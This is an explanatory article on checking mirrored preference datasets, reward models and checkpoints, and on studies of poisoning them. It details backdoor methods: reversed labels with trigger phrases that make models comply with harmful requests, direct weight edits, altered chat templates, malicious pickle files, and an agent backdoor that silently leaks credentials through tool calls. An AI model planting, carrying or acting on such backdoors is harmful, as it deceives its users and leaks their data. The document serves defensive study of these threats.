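# Verifying preference datasets, reward models and model weights obtained through mirrors and caches

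## How preference data, reward models and checkpoints reach a training run

Pretraining on a large body of text teaches a language model to continue text. Post-training then turns it into a system that answers questions with the tone and limits its makers choose. Many teams do post-training with files that other people made. A university group or a small company might download an existing model, a collection of judgments about which answers are better, and perhaps a second model that scores answers. One reason is cost. Lambert's textbook on post-training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), puts the data budgets that open groups cannot afford at roughly $100,000 to $1 million.

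Teams usually download preference data, reward models and checkpoints from a hub, a public service such as Hugging Face where publishers upload models and datasets. The files often come through copies on servers that neither the publisher nor the downloading team runs. Whether the files are still the ones the publisher released is a separate question from whether they are safe to train on, although people tend to call both "integrity".

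### The files and what training does with them

These downloads are called artifacts. The term covers any file or set of files that a training pipeline fetches, including small ones such as configurations and tokenizers (a tokenizer determines how text is split into units).

A preference pair is a prompt with two answers and a label that marks one as "chosen" and the other as "rejected". Lambert writes that in most of the popular datasets for training directly on pairs, a strong language model rather than a person picked the chosen answer, a practice that began with the UltraFeedback dataset. In the pairs for Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the label only records which model wrote each answer. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters wrote the chosen answers, and one with 0.6 billion wrote the rejected ones.

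A reward model turns pairs into scores. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, $r(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$. Training fits these numbers to the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons in which the probability that the chosen answer $y_c$ beats the rejected answer $y_r$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

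Training tries to reduce the loss on each pair, which is $-\log P$. If the chosen answer already scores 2 points higher, $P$ is 0.88, the loss is 0.13, and training widens the gap with a gradient of only 0.12. Swapping the label on that pair raises the loss to 2.13 and produces a gradient of 0.88 in the opposite direction. Because the model had ranked the pair correctly, the wrong label's gradient is about seven times as large as the correct label's.

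In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes answers, the trained reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Lambert says preference training mostly teaches style and other qualities that are hard to write down as rules, though early work also used it to make models helpful and harmless.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced, does without the separate reward model. Its loss has the same shape as the one above, with a different quantity in place of the score:

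$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

This measures how much more probable the answer $y$ is under the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, than under a frozen reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a copy of the starting model. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps $\pi_\theta$ close to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Lambert recommends that most practitioners start with methods of this kind and machine-labeled pairs. Without a separate reward model, there is one fewer artifact to check for alterations, but the labels in the dataset affect the model's weights directly.

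A checkpoint is a saved set of model weights. The starting model and the reward model are both checkpoints. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) separates artifacts whose behavior a person can work out by reading them, such as scripts and prompt templates, from trained artifacts, whose behavior is encoded in learned numbers and can't be seen by inspecting them. A preference dataset falls somewhere between the two, because anyone can read a pair but its effect appears only after training.

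### The route from the publisher to the training machine

Suppose a team wants a dataset of 60,000 preference pairs and a reward model, both published on Hugging Face. The team's connection to Hugging Face is slow, so the team downloads both through a regional mirror, a server that offers copies of Hugging Face's files. The office also runs a cache, which keeps each file after the first download and serves it to later requests.

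Sending downloads through a mirror or cache takes one line of configuration, because the hub's Python library reads the hub's address from a variable called HF_ENDPOINT. Hugging Face's *Environment variables* describes the variable as intended for organizations with a private hub. MindNLP's *Use mirror to download models and datasets*, a guide for users of a machine-learning toolkit, uses it to reach mirrors when network trouble blocks the hub. Pulp's *hf cli integration* points it at an organization's own caching server. The team's requests go from the workstation to the cache, then to the mirror, then to the hub.

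Bytes could change at six points along the way.

The first is the publisher's account. Anyone with the password or an upload token can replace the dataset. According to Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)*, a download takes the latest commit on the main branch unless the user names a revision, so the replacement spreads quickly. To avoid automatically getting the newest version, a team can request one fixed version by its identifier, which is called revision pinning.

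At the next stage, the hub itself, an intruder could alter stored files under the publisher's name without access to the publisher's account. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025), which presents a design for checking artifacts as they load into a graphics processor, lists a compromised hub as a threat, along with interception of files on their way to or from the hub.

A mirror's operator chooses which files to serve, in which version, and to whom, and the team may not know who that operator is. An office cache is run by people the team trusts, but it serves whatever it received, so one bad file reaches every colleague who requests it until someone clears it.

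Format conversion can happen at almost any step. The hub automatically converts eligible datasets to Parquet, a table format, so a team that uses the Parquet version gets files the publisher did not upload. Third parties also publish quantized copies of models, which store the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory. Conversion changes nearly every byte of a file, even when it is done honestly.

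The local disk is the last stage before the training run. Hugging Face's *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system* describes a cache that names each downloaded file by its hash. The name stays the same if someone later edits the contents. Gan and Ghodsi mention an intern at ByteDance who sabotaged the company's internal models, and they argue for checking artifacts, ideally before every use, because a check at download can't detect later changes. These checks take time. Hashing GPT2-XL, a small model by present standards with about 1.6 billion parameters, took up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor.

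### What a hash and a signature do

A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 computes a short, fixed-length value, called a digest, from a file of any size. A SHA-256 digest is 256 bits long. Changing a single label in the file produces a completely different digest. Nobody can feasibly find two files with the same digest, or work back from a digest to a file that produces it. A team that has the right digest can therefore recognize the right file even if it came from an untrusted mirror. The difficulty is getting the right digest. The hub's command-line tool has a command, "hf cache verify", that compares local files with the checksums on the hub. But HF_ENDPOINT sets the hub's address, so on the team's machines that lookup would presumably also go through the cache and the mirror, and a mirror that swapped the file could swap the checksum too.

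A digital signature ties a digest to a key. The publisher hashes the artifact, or a manifest (a list of its files with the digest of each), and signs the result with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature fits the exact bytes they received, and nobody can make a valid signature without the private key. The signature can come through the same mirror as the file, because the team needs a trusted route only for the public key or the identity behind it. When Google announced the first stable version of a model-signing library, it said users could check that the model in use is exactly the one its developers created, assuming nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. Google also listed datasets among the project's future goals, so the library would not yet cover the 60,000 pairs.

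### Tampering in transit and poisoning at the source

An attacker who controls the mirror, the cache, a network link or the disk can make any change to a file in transit, after the publisher has finished it, such as inverting all 60,000 labels or putting a different reward model under the old file name. Every change alters the file's digest, so the team can detect even the smallest edit by comparing that digest with one it got independently from the publisher.

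Poisoning at the source means altering the data before the publisher computes the digest. The attacker might contribute bad pairs to a public collection effort, or work for the publisher. The attacker usually has less freedom this way, since the additions have to survive the publisher's own filtering and may make up only a small share of the data. But the publisher unknowingly hashes and signs the poisoned dataset, so when the mirror delivers it unchanged, it passes every check the team runs.

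An attack through a stolen account falls between tampering in transit and tampering at the source. The thief uploads new files and the hub lists matching digests, so a team that checks the files against the hub's current digests won't notice the change. A team will notice if it recorded the digests last month or requires a signature from a key the thief doesn't have. The distinction between transit and source therefore depends on whether the change came before or after someone recorded the digest that the team compares against.

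Conversion doesn't fit this scheme well, because honest and malicious conversions both change the digest. The team can't tell which it has from a mismatch with the original.

### Six premises behind "verified, so safe to train on"

Someone on the team checks the signature and writes in the run log: "This release is verified, so it is safe to train on." For the second half to follow from the first, all of these have to hold:

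1. The bytes are the intended ones.
2. The expected party published them.
3. The version is current, and the same one that everybody else gets.
4. The artifact was made as claimed.
5. Any converted copy matches the original.
6. The content is harmless.

Each can fail while the other five stand.

Gan and Ghodsi cite work by Carlini and colleagues on datasets that publishers distribute as lists of web addresses. When one of the domains expires, anyone can buy it and serve different data from the same address. The list is still genuine and up to date, but the data that arrives is no longer what the publisher saw, even if the replacement is harmless. Verification can also fail because it covers too little. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) tested its attack against what it describes as common practice, in which publishers sign some files, such as the weights, and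 leave templates and metadata unsigned. The attack succeeded. Signing the whole bundle and checking it at the time of use would stop the attack.

The second premise fails when a stranger uploads an exact copy of the dataset under a similar account name and the team downloads that copy instead. The files are correct for now, but if the team keeps downloading from that account, it will get whatever the stranger uploads next.

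The third can fail just because the network is slow. According to the current edition of Hugging Face's *Environment variables*, the library waits ten seconds by default for a server to answer its request for the latest metadata, then falls back on files already in the local cache. If the publisher has since removed 2,000 pairs that duplicated a public test set, the team's older copy still has a correct digest and a valid signature, but it is out of date. A mirror operator who wanted to keep the team on the old version could get the same result by not answering the request.

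An example of the fourth is a reward model that the right publisher signed and described as trained on human comparisons, when a language model supplied the labels. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that nobody can repeat a training run and get the same bytes, so a matching hash does not show whether the checkpoint came from the procedure its documentation describes.

Only the fifth premise is backed by a recent measurement. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded repositories of models in GGUF, a file format for running quantized models on local machines. Two contained no weight file, and none of the other 198 recorded enough about the conversion for an outsider to repeat it and compare the bytes. Two honest people can convert the same weights with the same settings and still get different files, because their compilers handle floating-point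 arithmetic differently. Whoever converts a model can sign the result, but the signature shows only who made the copy, not whether it is faithful. The missing records are not evidence of tampering. When Liu and Tsai supplied two details that the published descriptions left out, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly.

The remaining premise concerns the data's content. Cesarano and Monperrus recount that in December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion samples used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. That material could have been present even if the first five premises all held. With preference data, it can be hard even to agree on what counts as harm. UltraFeedback's raw labels score each answer on helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following, but *Helpful or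 Safe?* points out that a widely used version combines the four scores into a single preference per prompt. When the more helpful answer is not the safer one, the label already reflects somebody's choice between them, even if the file passes every check. Reading the pairs would reveal some of these problems, but at a minute per pair, the team's 60,000 would take one person 1,000 hours.

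## What altered preference data can do to a model

Spending 1,000 hours reading all 60,000 pairs would be worthwhile only if a small number of bad ones could do real damage. Since 2023, researchers have tested this by altering preference datasets, usually between 0.5% and 10% of the pairs, and training models on the result. Some of these attacks completely controlled how a model answered certain prompts, while others had little effect even with far more altered data. The share of altered pairs often matters less than which pairs the attacker alters and which stages of training they are used in.

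### One reversed label, and many

In the earlier example of a pair with a gap of 2 points, reversing the label raised the Bradley–Terry loss, $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, from 0.13 to 2.13 and replaced a gradient of 0.12 with one of 0.88 in the opposite direction. Reversing a label shifts the gradient with respect to the gap by exactly 1, however large the gap is. At a gap of 5, for example, the two gradients are 0.007 and 0.993.

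Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, proved a matching result for a simplified form of DPO, in which the model scores each answer as a weighted sum of fixed features and training adjusts only the weights. Each reversed label shifts the training gradient by a fixed vector, no matter how far training has progressed, and the length of that vector is at most $2\beta$. Suppose an attacker wants training to end at one particular model, and the clean data would pull away from that model with a total gradient $g$. The attacker then has to reverse at least

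$$\frac{\lVert g \rVert}{2\beta}$$

labels. If $g$ has length 100 and $\beta$ is 0.1, that means at least 500.

Because $g$ is a sum over all pairs, doubling the dataset with the same mix of pairs roughly doubles this minimum. Yang and colleagues cite a similar result by Nika and colleagues for attackers who add pairs instead of reversing labels. The bound limits someone who contributes pairs to a large public collection, but not a mirror operator, who can reverse as many labels as they like. It does not guarantee that an attack can succeed, since no set of reversals can reach some targets. The theory also assumes that the attacker knows the whole dataset and the features. Yang and colleagues tested their methods on synthetic data and on features from a real preference dataset, not by training a full language model.

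Reversing labels at random makes a model less certain, but it still ranks the answers correctly as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. If a fraction $p$ of otherwise identical comparisons are mislabeled, the average loss is lowest when the two answers' scores differ by $\log\frac{1-p}{p}$, which is 2.9 when 5% of the labels are wrong and 2.2 when 10% are. A backdoor is behavior that stays hidden until a particular input appears. Correct labels don't offset the reversed labels that create it, because the reversed ones may be the only labels for that input, even if they make up just 1% of the dataset.

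Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, measured how much it matters which labels are reversed when there is no backdoor. They trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 pairs from two public safety datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix, and scored them on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. The smaller model scored 92.3 on safety when trained on clean data and 92.8 when a random 5% of labels were reversed, though its score on ordinary chat fell from 89 to 84. Reversing only 0.5% of labels, on about 510 pairs chosen for their relevance to safety, cut its safety score to 83.1. Reversing 5% chosen in the same way cut it to 71.8 without lowering the chat score.

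To make that selection, an attacker needs a reward model trained on the same data and tools for inspecting its internals. Anyone can train such a model when the dataset is public. Shi and colleagues did not train a language model against the damaged reward models, so it is unknown how much of the harm would reach users.

### The first experiments

In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) reversed 5% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF and used the result to train a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with RLHF. They wanted the model to give longer answers, which cost more when a provider charges by the token (a word or piece of a word). Their attacker is an annotator who can reverse labels but not write text, and who uses a clean reward model to choose the pairs. The poisoned model gave a longer answer than the clean one on 73% of test prompts, compared with 57% when suitable pairs were chosen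 at random and around 50% expected from an attack with no effect. The reward model's accuracy on safety comparisons fell by only one point, to 69%, so a team that ran the usual checks would probably not have noticed the attack.

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) describes a more dangerous attack, which trains a model to comply with any harmful request that contains a secret string. The attacker knows nothing about the model and alters only a few percent of the data. In *GREAT* (2025), Dutta, Xu and colleagues reran this attack on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human comparisons. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters gave harmful answers to 71% of violent requests containing the string when 1% of the pairs were poisoned, and to 87% when 10% were. These models also gave harmful answers to 24% and 28% of normal inputs, so they were not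 very safe to begin with.

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) aimed to make a model mention a particular company or group favorably or unfavorably in its everyday answers, without using a secret string. Their attacker can add pairs to a public dataset but cannot control how anyone trains on it. They added 2,000 pairs (4.6% of its size) to the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and 3,500 pairs (1%) to Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), which takes its labels from votes on Reddit.

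On HH-RLHF, a clean reward model scored the attacker's kind of answer above the originally chosen one 22% of the time, and a poisoned reward model did so 88% of the time. On SHP, the figure rose from 65% to 90%. SHP's original answers are Reddit replies, and the clean model probably scored the attacker's answers above most of them because the attacker's were machine-written. Poisoning left accuracy on clean test pairs at about 72% on both datasets. Baumgärtner and colleagues then had a language model write 32 answers to each prompt and trained it on the one the reward model scored highest. In most of their experiments, a single round of this training doubled how often the mentions the attacker wanted appeared.

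PoisonBench (Fu and colleagues, 2025) assesses how vulnerable language models are to poisoned preference data. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) adapted PoisonBench's training pipeline and got a much weaker attack, partly because of where in training the poison enters.

### Poison at one stage or two

A fixed string is easy to search for and has no effect until somebody types it. Dutta and colleagues therefore built backdoors that a broad class of natural wording activates, including wording that never occurred in the training data. They tested six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on HH-RLHF and assumed that the attacker doesn't know how the victim trains. On wording it had not seen, Llama 3.1 gave harmful answers in 72% of cases with 1% of the pairs poisoned and in 86% with 10%. The fixed-string attack reached 48% and 51%, respectively,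 on the same test. The new attack also worked, slightly less well, when they replaced DPO with a separate reward model and PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF.

Before preference training, a model usually goes through supervised fine-tuning, which trains it on prompts paired with example answers. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned the data for the two stages separately and together. They used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion, and took their preference pairs from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. Their attacker wants the model to comply with harmful requests when a fixed phrase appears. The attacker chooses which examples to alter at random, so the attack requires no knowledge of the model.

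On the smallest Qwen3 model, poisoning only the supervised fine-tuning data achieved nothing after clean DPO, even when the attacker altered 4% of the refusal examples. Poisoning only the DPO data succeeded on 93% of test prompts with 1.5% of the pairs altered and on all of them with 2%. When the attacker poisoned both stages, altering 0.5% of the refusal examples (about 22 out of 4,500) and 1% of the preference pairs was enough for 100% success.

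Sanderson and colleagues describe the first backdoor as dormant rather than gone after clean DPO, but one of their tests partly contradicts this. When they poisoned supervised fine-tuning, ran clean DPO, and then trained against a poisoned reward model, the backdoor did not come back. A round of DPO on trusted pairs therefore looks more useful than "dormant" implies for a team that suspects its fine-tuning data.

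Poisoning a reward model's data was much weaker on its own. Altering 5% of the pairs before PPO left the attack's success rate near zero. When the attacker also altered 2% of the refusal examples, the attack worked on the larger models but not on the smallest. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers the model produces, so a high reward for harmful answers has no effect if the model never writes one.

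This would also explain why Dutta and colleagues succeeded with PPO where poisoning the reward data alone had failed, since they also used their poisoned data for supervised fine-tuning. Baumgärtner and colleagues, who also poisoned both stages, found that their attack weakened when the reward model and the language model were trained on separate data. A team can separate the data without detecting any poisoned pairs, provided the two datasets don't come from the same compromised source.

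### Learning a preference without acting on it

Wu and colleagues mostly studied supervised fine-tuning, where their attacks succeeded on 82% to 100% of test inputs with 2% to 10% of the data poisoned. In their one DPO experiment, they trained two public models, Pythia 2.8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on HH-RLHF with 10% of the pairs poisoned. Both models had already been fine-tuned on clean data. The attacker, who supplies the dataset but doesn't control training, wanted the models to express a negative opinion of AI whenever the subject came up.

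Before training, Pythia gave the attacker's answer a higher probability than the alternative in 6.5% of the poisoned pairs, and Qwen did so in 1.3%. After training, the figures were 98.7% and 99.6%. But when the models wrote their own answers to new prompts on the subject, Pythia expressed the negative opinion in 30% of cases and Qwen in 7%, up from 1% each.

The DPO loss leaves room for exactly this. It depends on how the probabilities of the two answers change relative to each other, and training can lower it without making the chosen answer any more likely. Suppose the attacker's answer starts with a log-probability of −120 and the neutral answer with −110. After training, they stand at −125 and −150. With $\beta = 0.1$, the quantity inside the sigmoid is

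$$0.1 \times \big[(-125 + 120) - (-150 + 110)\big] = 3.5$$

and the loss is 0.03, so the model has almost nothing left to learn from this pair. It now strongly prefers the attacker's answer to the neutral one. Yet the attacker's answer has become about 150 times less likely than before, and the lost probability has gone to other answers that appear in neither half of the pair. Wu and colleagues offer the relative nature of the loss as a possible explanation, but they did not test it against others.

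Some of the near-perfect learning may be memorization, because it was measured on the same pairs the models had trained on. Each configuration was also run only once, and another run could give different percentages.

The contrast with the earlier DPO results is still large:

| Experiment | Where the poison entered | Share altered | Model | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanderson and colleagues | DPO only | 1.5% | Qwen3 1.7B | 93% |
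| Dutta and colleagues | Fine-tuning and DPO | 1% | Llama 3.1 8B | 72% |
| Wu and colleagues | DPO only | 10% | Pythia 2.8B | 30% |
| Wu and colleagues | DPO only | 10% | Qwen2.5 7B | 7% |

The clean fine-tuning in Wu and colleagues' experiment can't be the whole explanation, because Sanderson and colleagues' attack on DPO alone also began from a clean model. The attackers' goals probably account for much of the rest. Sanderson and colleagues wanted a model to stop refusing. The main alternative to refusing is complying, so training that makes refusals less likely achieves much of that goal. Wu and colleagues wanted a model to express a specific opinion, and in their pairs the rejected answer gave similar information without it. A model can avoid the rejected answer and still choose from many other neutral ones. A fixed phrase is also easier to recognize than a subject that people can raise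 in any words.

If this is right, downloaded preference pairs are more dangerous to a model's refusals than to its opinions, at least when the team's fine-tuning data is clean. No study has compared attacks on refusals with attacks on opinions using the same model and the same share of poisoned pairs.

### What the attacker must know, and how large the models are

The strongest backdoor results did not depend on inside knowledge, but subtler attacks usually do. In *DPOison-VL*, Jian and Yang (2026) attacked models that answer questions about images. They changed only the images in the preference data, too slightly for a person to see, and left every prompt, answer and label correct. With 2% of the data poisoned, Qwen3-VL with 2 billion parameters misread the color of a traffic light as the attacker wanted in 98% of cases. With 5% poisoned, the version with 8 billion parameters got the color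 of a car wrong in 86% of cases. Random image changes of the same size had almost no effect.

Checking the labels wouldn't reveal this attack, because the labels are right. But the attacker needs the exact weights of the model the victim starts from, which are easy to get if the model is public and the attacker guesses which one the team will choose. Jian and Yang report that the attack transfers between models to some degree. It's an open question whether an equally hard-to-see attack would work in text, where even the smallest edit replaces a character that a reader or a program can compare.

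The language models in these experiments are small by current standards, and the largest, Baumgärtner and colleagues' FLAN-T5 XXL, has 11 billion parameters. The results are mixed on whether larger models are more vulnerable. In Sanderson and colleagues' PPO experiments, the larger models were the vulnerable ones. In Dutta and colleagues' experiments, the success rate on unseen wording at 1% poison rose from 42% for a model with 1.3 billion parameters to 72% for one with 8 billion. The larger of Wu and colleagues' two models was more resistant, though it came from a different family. Among the image models, the smaller Qwen3-VL was easier to attack on one task and the larger on another. Extending any of these trends to a model with hundreds of billions of parameters would be guesswork.

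Many teams also mix several datasets, which dilutes the bad pairs in any one of them, whereas the poisoned shares in the experiments are fractions of everything the model sees at that stage. If 600 of the running example's 60,000 pairs were bad and the team mixed that dataset with 540,000 pairs from elsewhere, the poisoned share would be 0.1%, a fifth of the lowest share in the experiments. An attacker who controls the mirror could compensate by altering more of the file.

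### Finding the altered pairs

Since the publisher's digest exposes any change in transit, filtering matters mainly for poison that was there before the publisher computed the digest.

Wu and colleagues tried two filters on their poisoned fine-tuning data, and both failed. The first took the common approach of looking for odd text, using perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. When set to flag at most 5% of clean examples, it caught 2.8% of the poisoned examples in one task and none in the other two. The second flagged examples that the model still did poorly on after some training, but the model had learned the poisoned examples more easily than the clean ones.

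In most of these tests, the filter ranked examples almost exactly backwards, with the poisoned ones as the least surprising. Wu and colleagues mention flagging the least surprising examples instead as a possible defense, which would have caught many of the poisoned ones. In the sentiment task, the clean texts were tweets and the poisoned ones were machine-written, and the filter may have picked up only that difference. That difference would disappear in a dataset where a model wrote every answer. A defender also can't tell in advance which end of the ranking to discard.

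Dutta and colleagues tested six published defenses on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 10% of the pairs poisoned. Without a defense, the backdoor attack succeeded on 76% of prompts with unseen wording. Five of the defenses, which included filters on the training data and checks on the finished model, left the success rate between 70% and 75%. The sixth, which merges the suspect model's weights with those of other models, lowered it to 53%. The researchers also asked GPT-5.2 to read the data and flag suspicious examples. It did better when they gave it more information about the backdoor, but a team that has just downloaded a dataset doesn't have that information.

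People could read a sample instead. If 1% of the team's 60,000 pairs were poisoned, a random 300 would include at least one bad pair with 95% probability, and reading them would take about five hours. Recognizing a bad pair is harder, because Baumgärtner and colleagues found their poisoned answers very similar to the originals in wording and meaning. Clean preference data also contains many labels that a reader might dispute (their reward models agreed with only about 72% of the clean test labels), so a few odd labels in a sample of 300 would not look like an attack.

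Shi and colleagues looked for bad preference pairs by examining the reward model's internal activity. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks that activity into thousands of separate features, many of which people can interpret. From 16,384 features they kept 32 related to safety, using GPT-4o to rate the candidates. They scored each pair by how much more strongly the chosen answer activated these features than the rejected answer did. Removing the lowest-scoring 4% of pairs raised the safety score from 92.3 to 94.2 for the smaller reward model and from 94.9 to 96.5 for the larger. Removing 4% at random made little difference.

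That cleanup used ordinary data that had not been deliberately poisoned. The method might do well against reversed labels, because reversing a pair's label also reverses the sign of its score, so the most damaging reversals should end up at the bottom of the ranking. Shi and colleagues did not test this. They also took the features from a reward model trained on the same data they were auditing. A team with a poisoned dataset would have to do the same or find a clean reward model elsewhere.

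### Training that tolerates bad labels, or does without them

Robust training keeps the bad pairs but is designed to limit their influence. In ordinary DPO, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers widens, so training keeps widening it. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) adds a penalty on large gaps. If the team allows for a fraction $\rho$ of wrong labels, the penalized loss is lowest at a gap of $\log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$, the same value that random errors at that rate would produce. For 5% wrong labels, this gap is 2.9.

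TPO was tested against plain DPO and two earlier robust versions, rDPO and Dr.DPO, on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Every method lost accuracy as the share of reversed labels grew. When the reversals were random, rDPO did best because it is designed to correct for random errors. When the attacker reversed the pairs with the widest score gaps, Dr.DPO did well at low reversal rates and TPO did best at higher ones. A team would need to know which attack it faced to choose among these methods.

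These tests measured how accurately a model ranks clean pairs, and none of them involved a backdoor. There is reason to expect less protection against a backdoor, because all the labels attached to it agree with one another and so don't stand out as errors during training. With a gap of 2.9 in favor of the attacker's answer, the model still assigns a 95% probability that this answer is the better one.

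Training without preference labels is the most complete protection against altered ones. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and training strengthens those that score above the group's average. Sanderson and colleagues point out that when a rule computes the score, for example by checking whether a mathematical answer is correct, there are no outside preference labels for an attacker to reverse. This protection comes from the rule, so a team that runs GRPO with a downloaded reward model loses it. Teams often download the problems and answer keys too, and an altered key would cause training to reward wrong answers. Sanderson and colleagues also cite Blagoev and colleagues, who poisoned GRPO when untrusted computers generated some of the answers.

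Teams can use rules to check a sum or run a program, but rules are hard to use for judging tone or whether a refusal was reasonable. For those qualities, most teams still depend on preference labels or on a reward model trained on them.

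## What altered reward models and checkpoints can do, and whether inspection finds it

A team that downloads a finished reward model or checkpoint gets a folder with one or more weight files, a tokenizer, a configuration file that specifies how to build the network, and often a chat template. The template is a short program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads. The team has no preference pairs to read. Someone who controls the mirror can change the numbers in the weights or replace any of the smaller files. If the weights come in an unsafe format, that person can also hide a program in the weight file that runs when the team loads the file.

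### Changed weights

The best-known early demonstration is PoisonGPT, from July 2023. Mithril Security, a French start-up, edited GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. The company uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under an account name one letter short of EleutherAI's. Its accuracy on a benchmark of toxic language was within 0.1% of the original's. PoisonGPT had no backdoor, because it gave the false answer to anyone who asked the question.

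In *BADENGRAM*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) put a backdoor into Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters released in August 2026. The model has a memory component that uses the words in the input to look up learned values in a large table. A small set of connecting weights controls how those values enter the rest of the computation. The attack changed only these connecting weights, which make up six tensors (named blocks of numbers) and 0.019% of the model.

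Fogel and colleagues made a separate altered version of the model for each of two public benchmarks of harmful requests, HarmBench and AdvBench. With the attacker's phrase in the prompt, the altered versions complied with 47.8% of HarmBench requests and 64% of AdvBench requests. Without the phrase, they complied with 0.9% of HarmBench requests and no AdvBench requests, compared with 1.7% and none for the original model. They would therefore have scored at least as safe as the original on a safety test that didn't include the phrase. One altered version answered 84 of 100 ordinary factual questions correctly, compared with 87 for the original, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

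The harm from altered weights may not show in the model's answers. *SilentCall* (2026) describes altered weights for agents, which are models that act by calling software tools. When a particular ordinary cue appears in the context, the agent makes one extra call that leaks credentials, but its reply to the user doesn't change. A reviewer would have to read the log of tool calls to notice the leak.

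Teams usually train a downloaded checkpoint further, but this doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe earlier experiments in which backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, the last of which made them harder to detect. Sanderson and colleagues did suppress the backdoor in their smallest model with a round of clean DPO. However, that backdoor came from a small amount of poisoned data, whereas an attacker who edits the weights directly can train one in as thoroughly as they like.

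### Changed files beside the weights

A model with genuine weights can still behave badly if the files that accompany them are wrong. A changed tokenizer can feed the model words the user didn't type, and a chat template can add instructions the user never sees. Fogel and colleagues built backdoors from such instructions before they worked on weights, and *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* also identifies unsigned templates as a weak point.

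A reward model reads prompts and answers through the same kinds of files, so altering those files can change its scores even when its weights match the publisher's digest.

These files are small and mostly readable, so a person can compare a suspicious template with the publisher's version line by line, which nobody can do with billions of weights.

### Code in the weight file

Many models come in formats based on pickle, Python's built-in way of saving objects. The standard save function of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, also uses pickle. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024) explains that a pickle file holds a sequence of instructions for rebuilding an object, and that these instructions can include a call to a function. An attacker can choose the function, so loading the file is enough to run the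 attacker's code. Researchers have found such malicious files on public hubs.

Such code can do whatever the user's account can do. It might change the 60,000 preference pairs on the same disk after the team has checked them, and leave the model untouched.

Casey and colleagues list eight groups of formats and mark only one, safetensors, as safe. The other seven vary in risk. With ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks, the attacker also has to get the victim to load additional metadata or run a supplied script.

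A safetensors file contains tensors and a short description of them. The loading software copies the numbers into memory and has no instructions to carry out, so the format prevents attacks that run code when a file is loaded. It can't prevent attacks that alter the weights, because altered weights are still just numbers and load normally. Fogel and colleagues' attack added no tensors and left the file's metadata unchanged, so inspecting the file's structure would not reveal it.

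Safetensors also doesn't store the model's architecture, so the software must get it from the configuration or from code. If the folder includes its own Python code and the user allows the library to run it, storing the weights as safetensors offers no protection against that code. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends ordinary malware scanning for code hidden in model files and treats poisoned weights as a separate problem that needs other methods.

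### How a corrupted reward model passes on its error

An altered language model harms the people who use it, whereas an altered reward model harms every model that a team trains against it. The size of the effect follows from the mathematics behind DPO. RLHF usually keeps the model close to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ too, with strength $\beta$, and the best possible result of training is then

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

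If the altered reward model scores one kind of answer too high by $\delta$, it multiplies the odds that the trained model gives that kind of answer by $e^{\delta/\beta}$. When $\delta$ is 0.3 and $\beta$ is 0.1, that factor is about 20. A kind of answer that would appear 0.1% of the time after training with the unaltered reward model would then appear about 2% of the time.

More training brings the model closer to this distorted optimum rather than averaging out the error, and the factor is the same for every model trained with the same settings.

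The factor multiplies an answer's existing probability, so an answer that untampered training would leave at one in a million rises only to 20 in a million. This fits the near-zero success of Sanderson and colleagues' attack on reward data alone. A corrupted reward model is therefore more dangerous for answers that a model already gives occasionally, such as a slanted opinion or a longer reply, than for answers it almost never gives.

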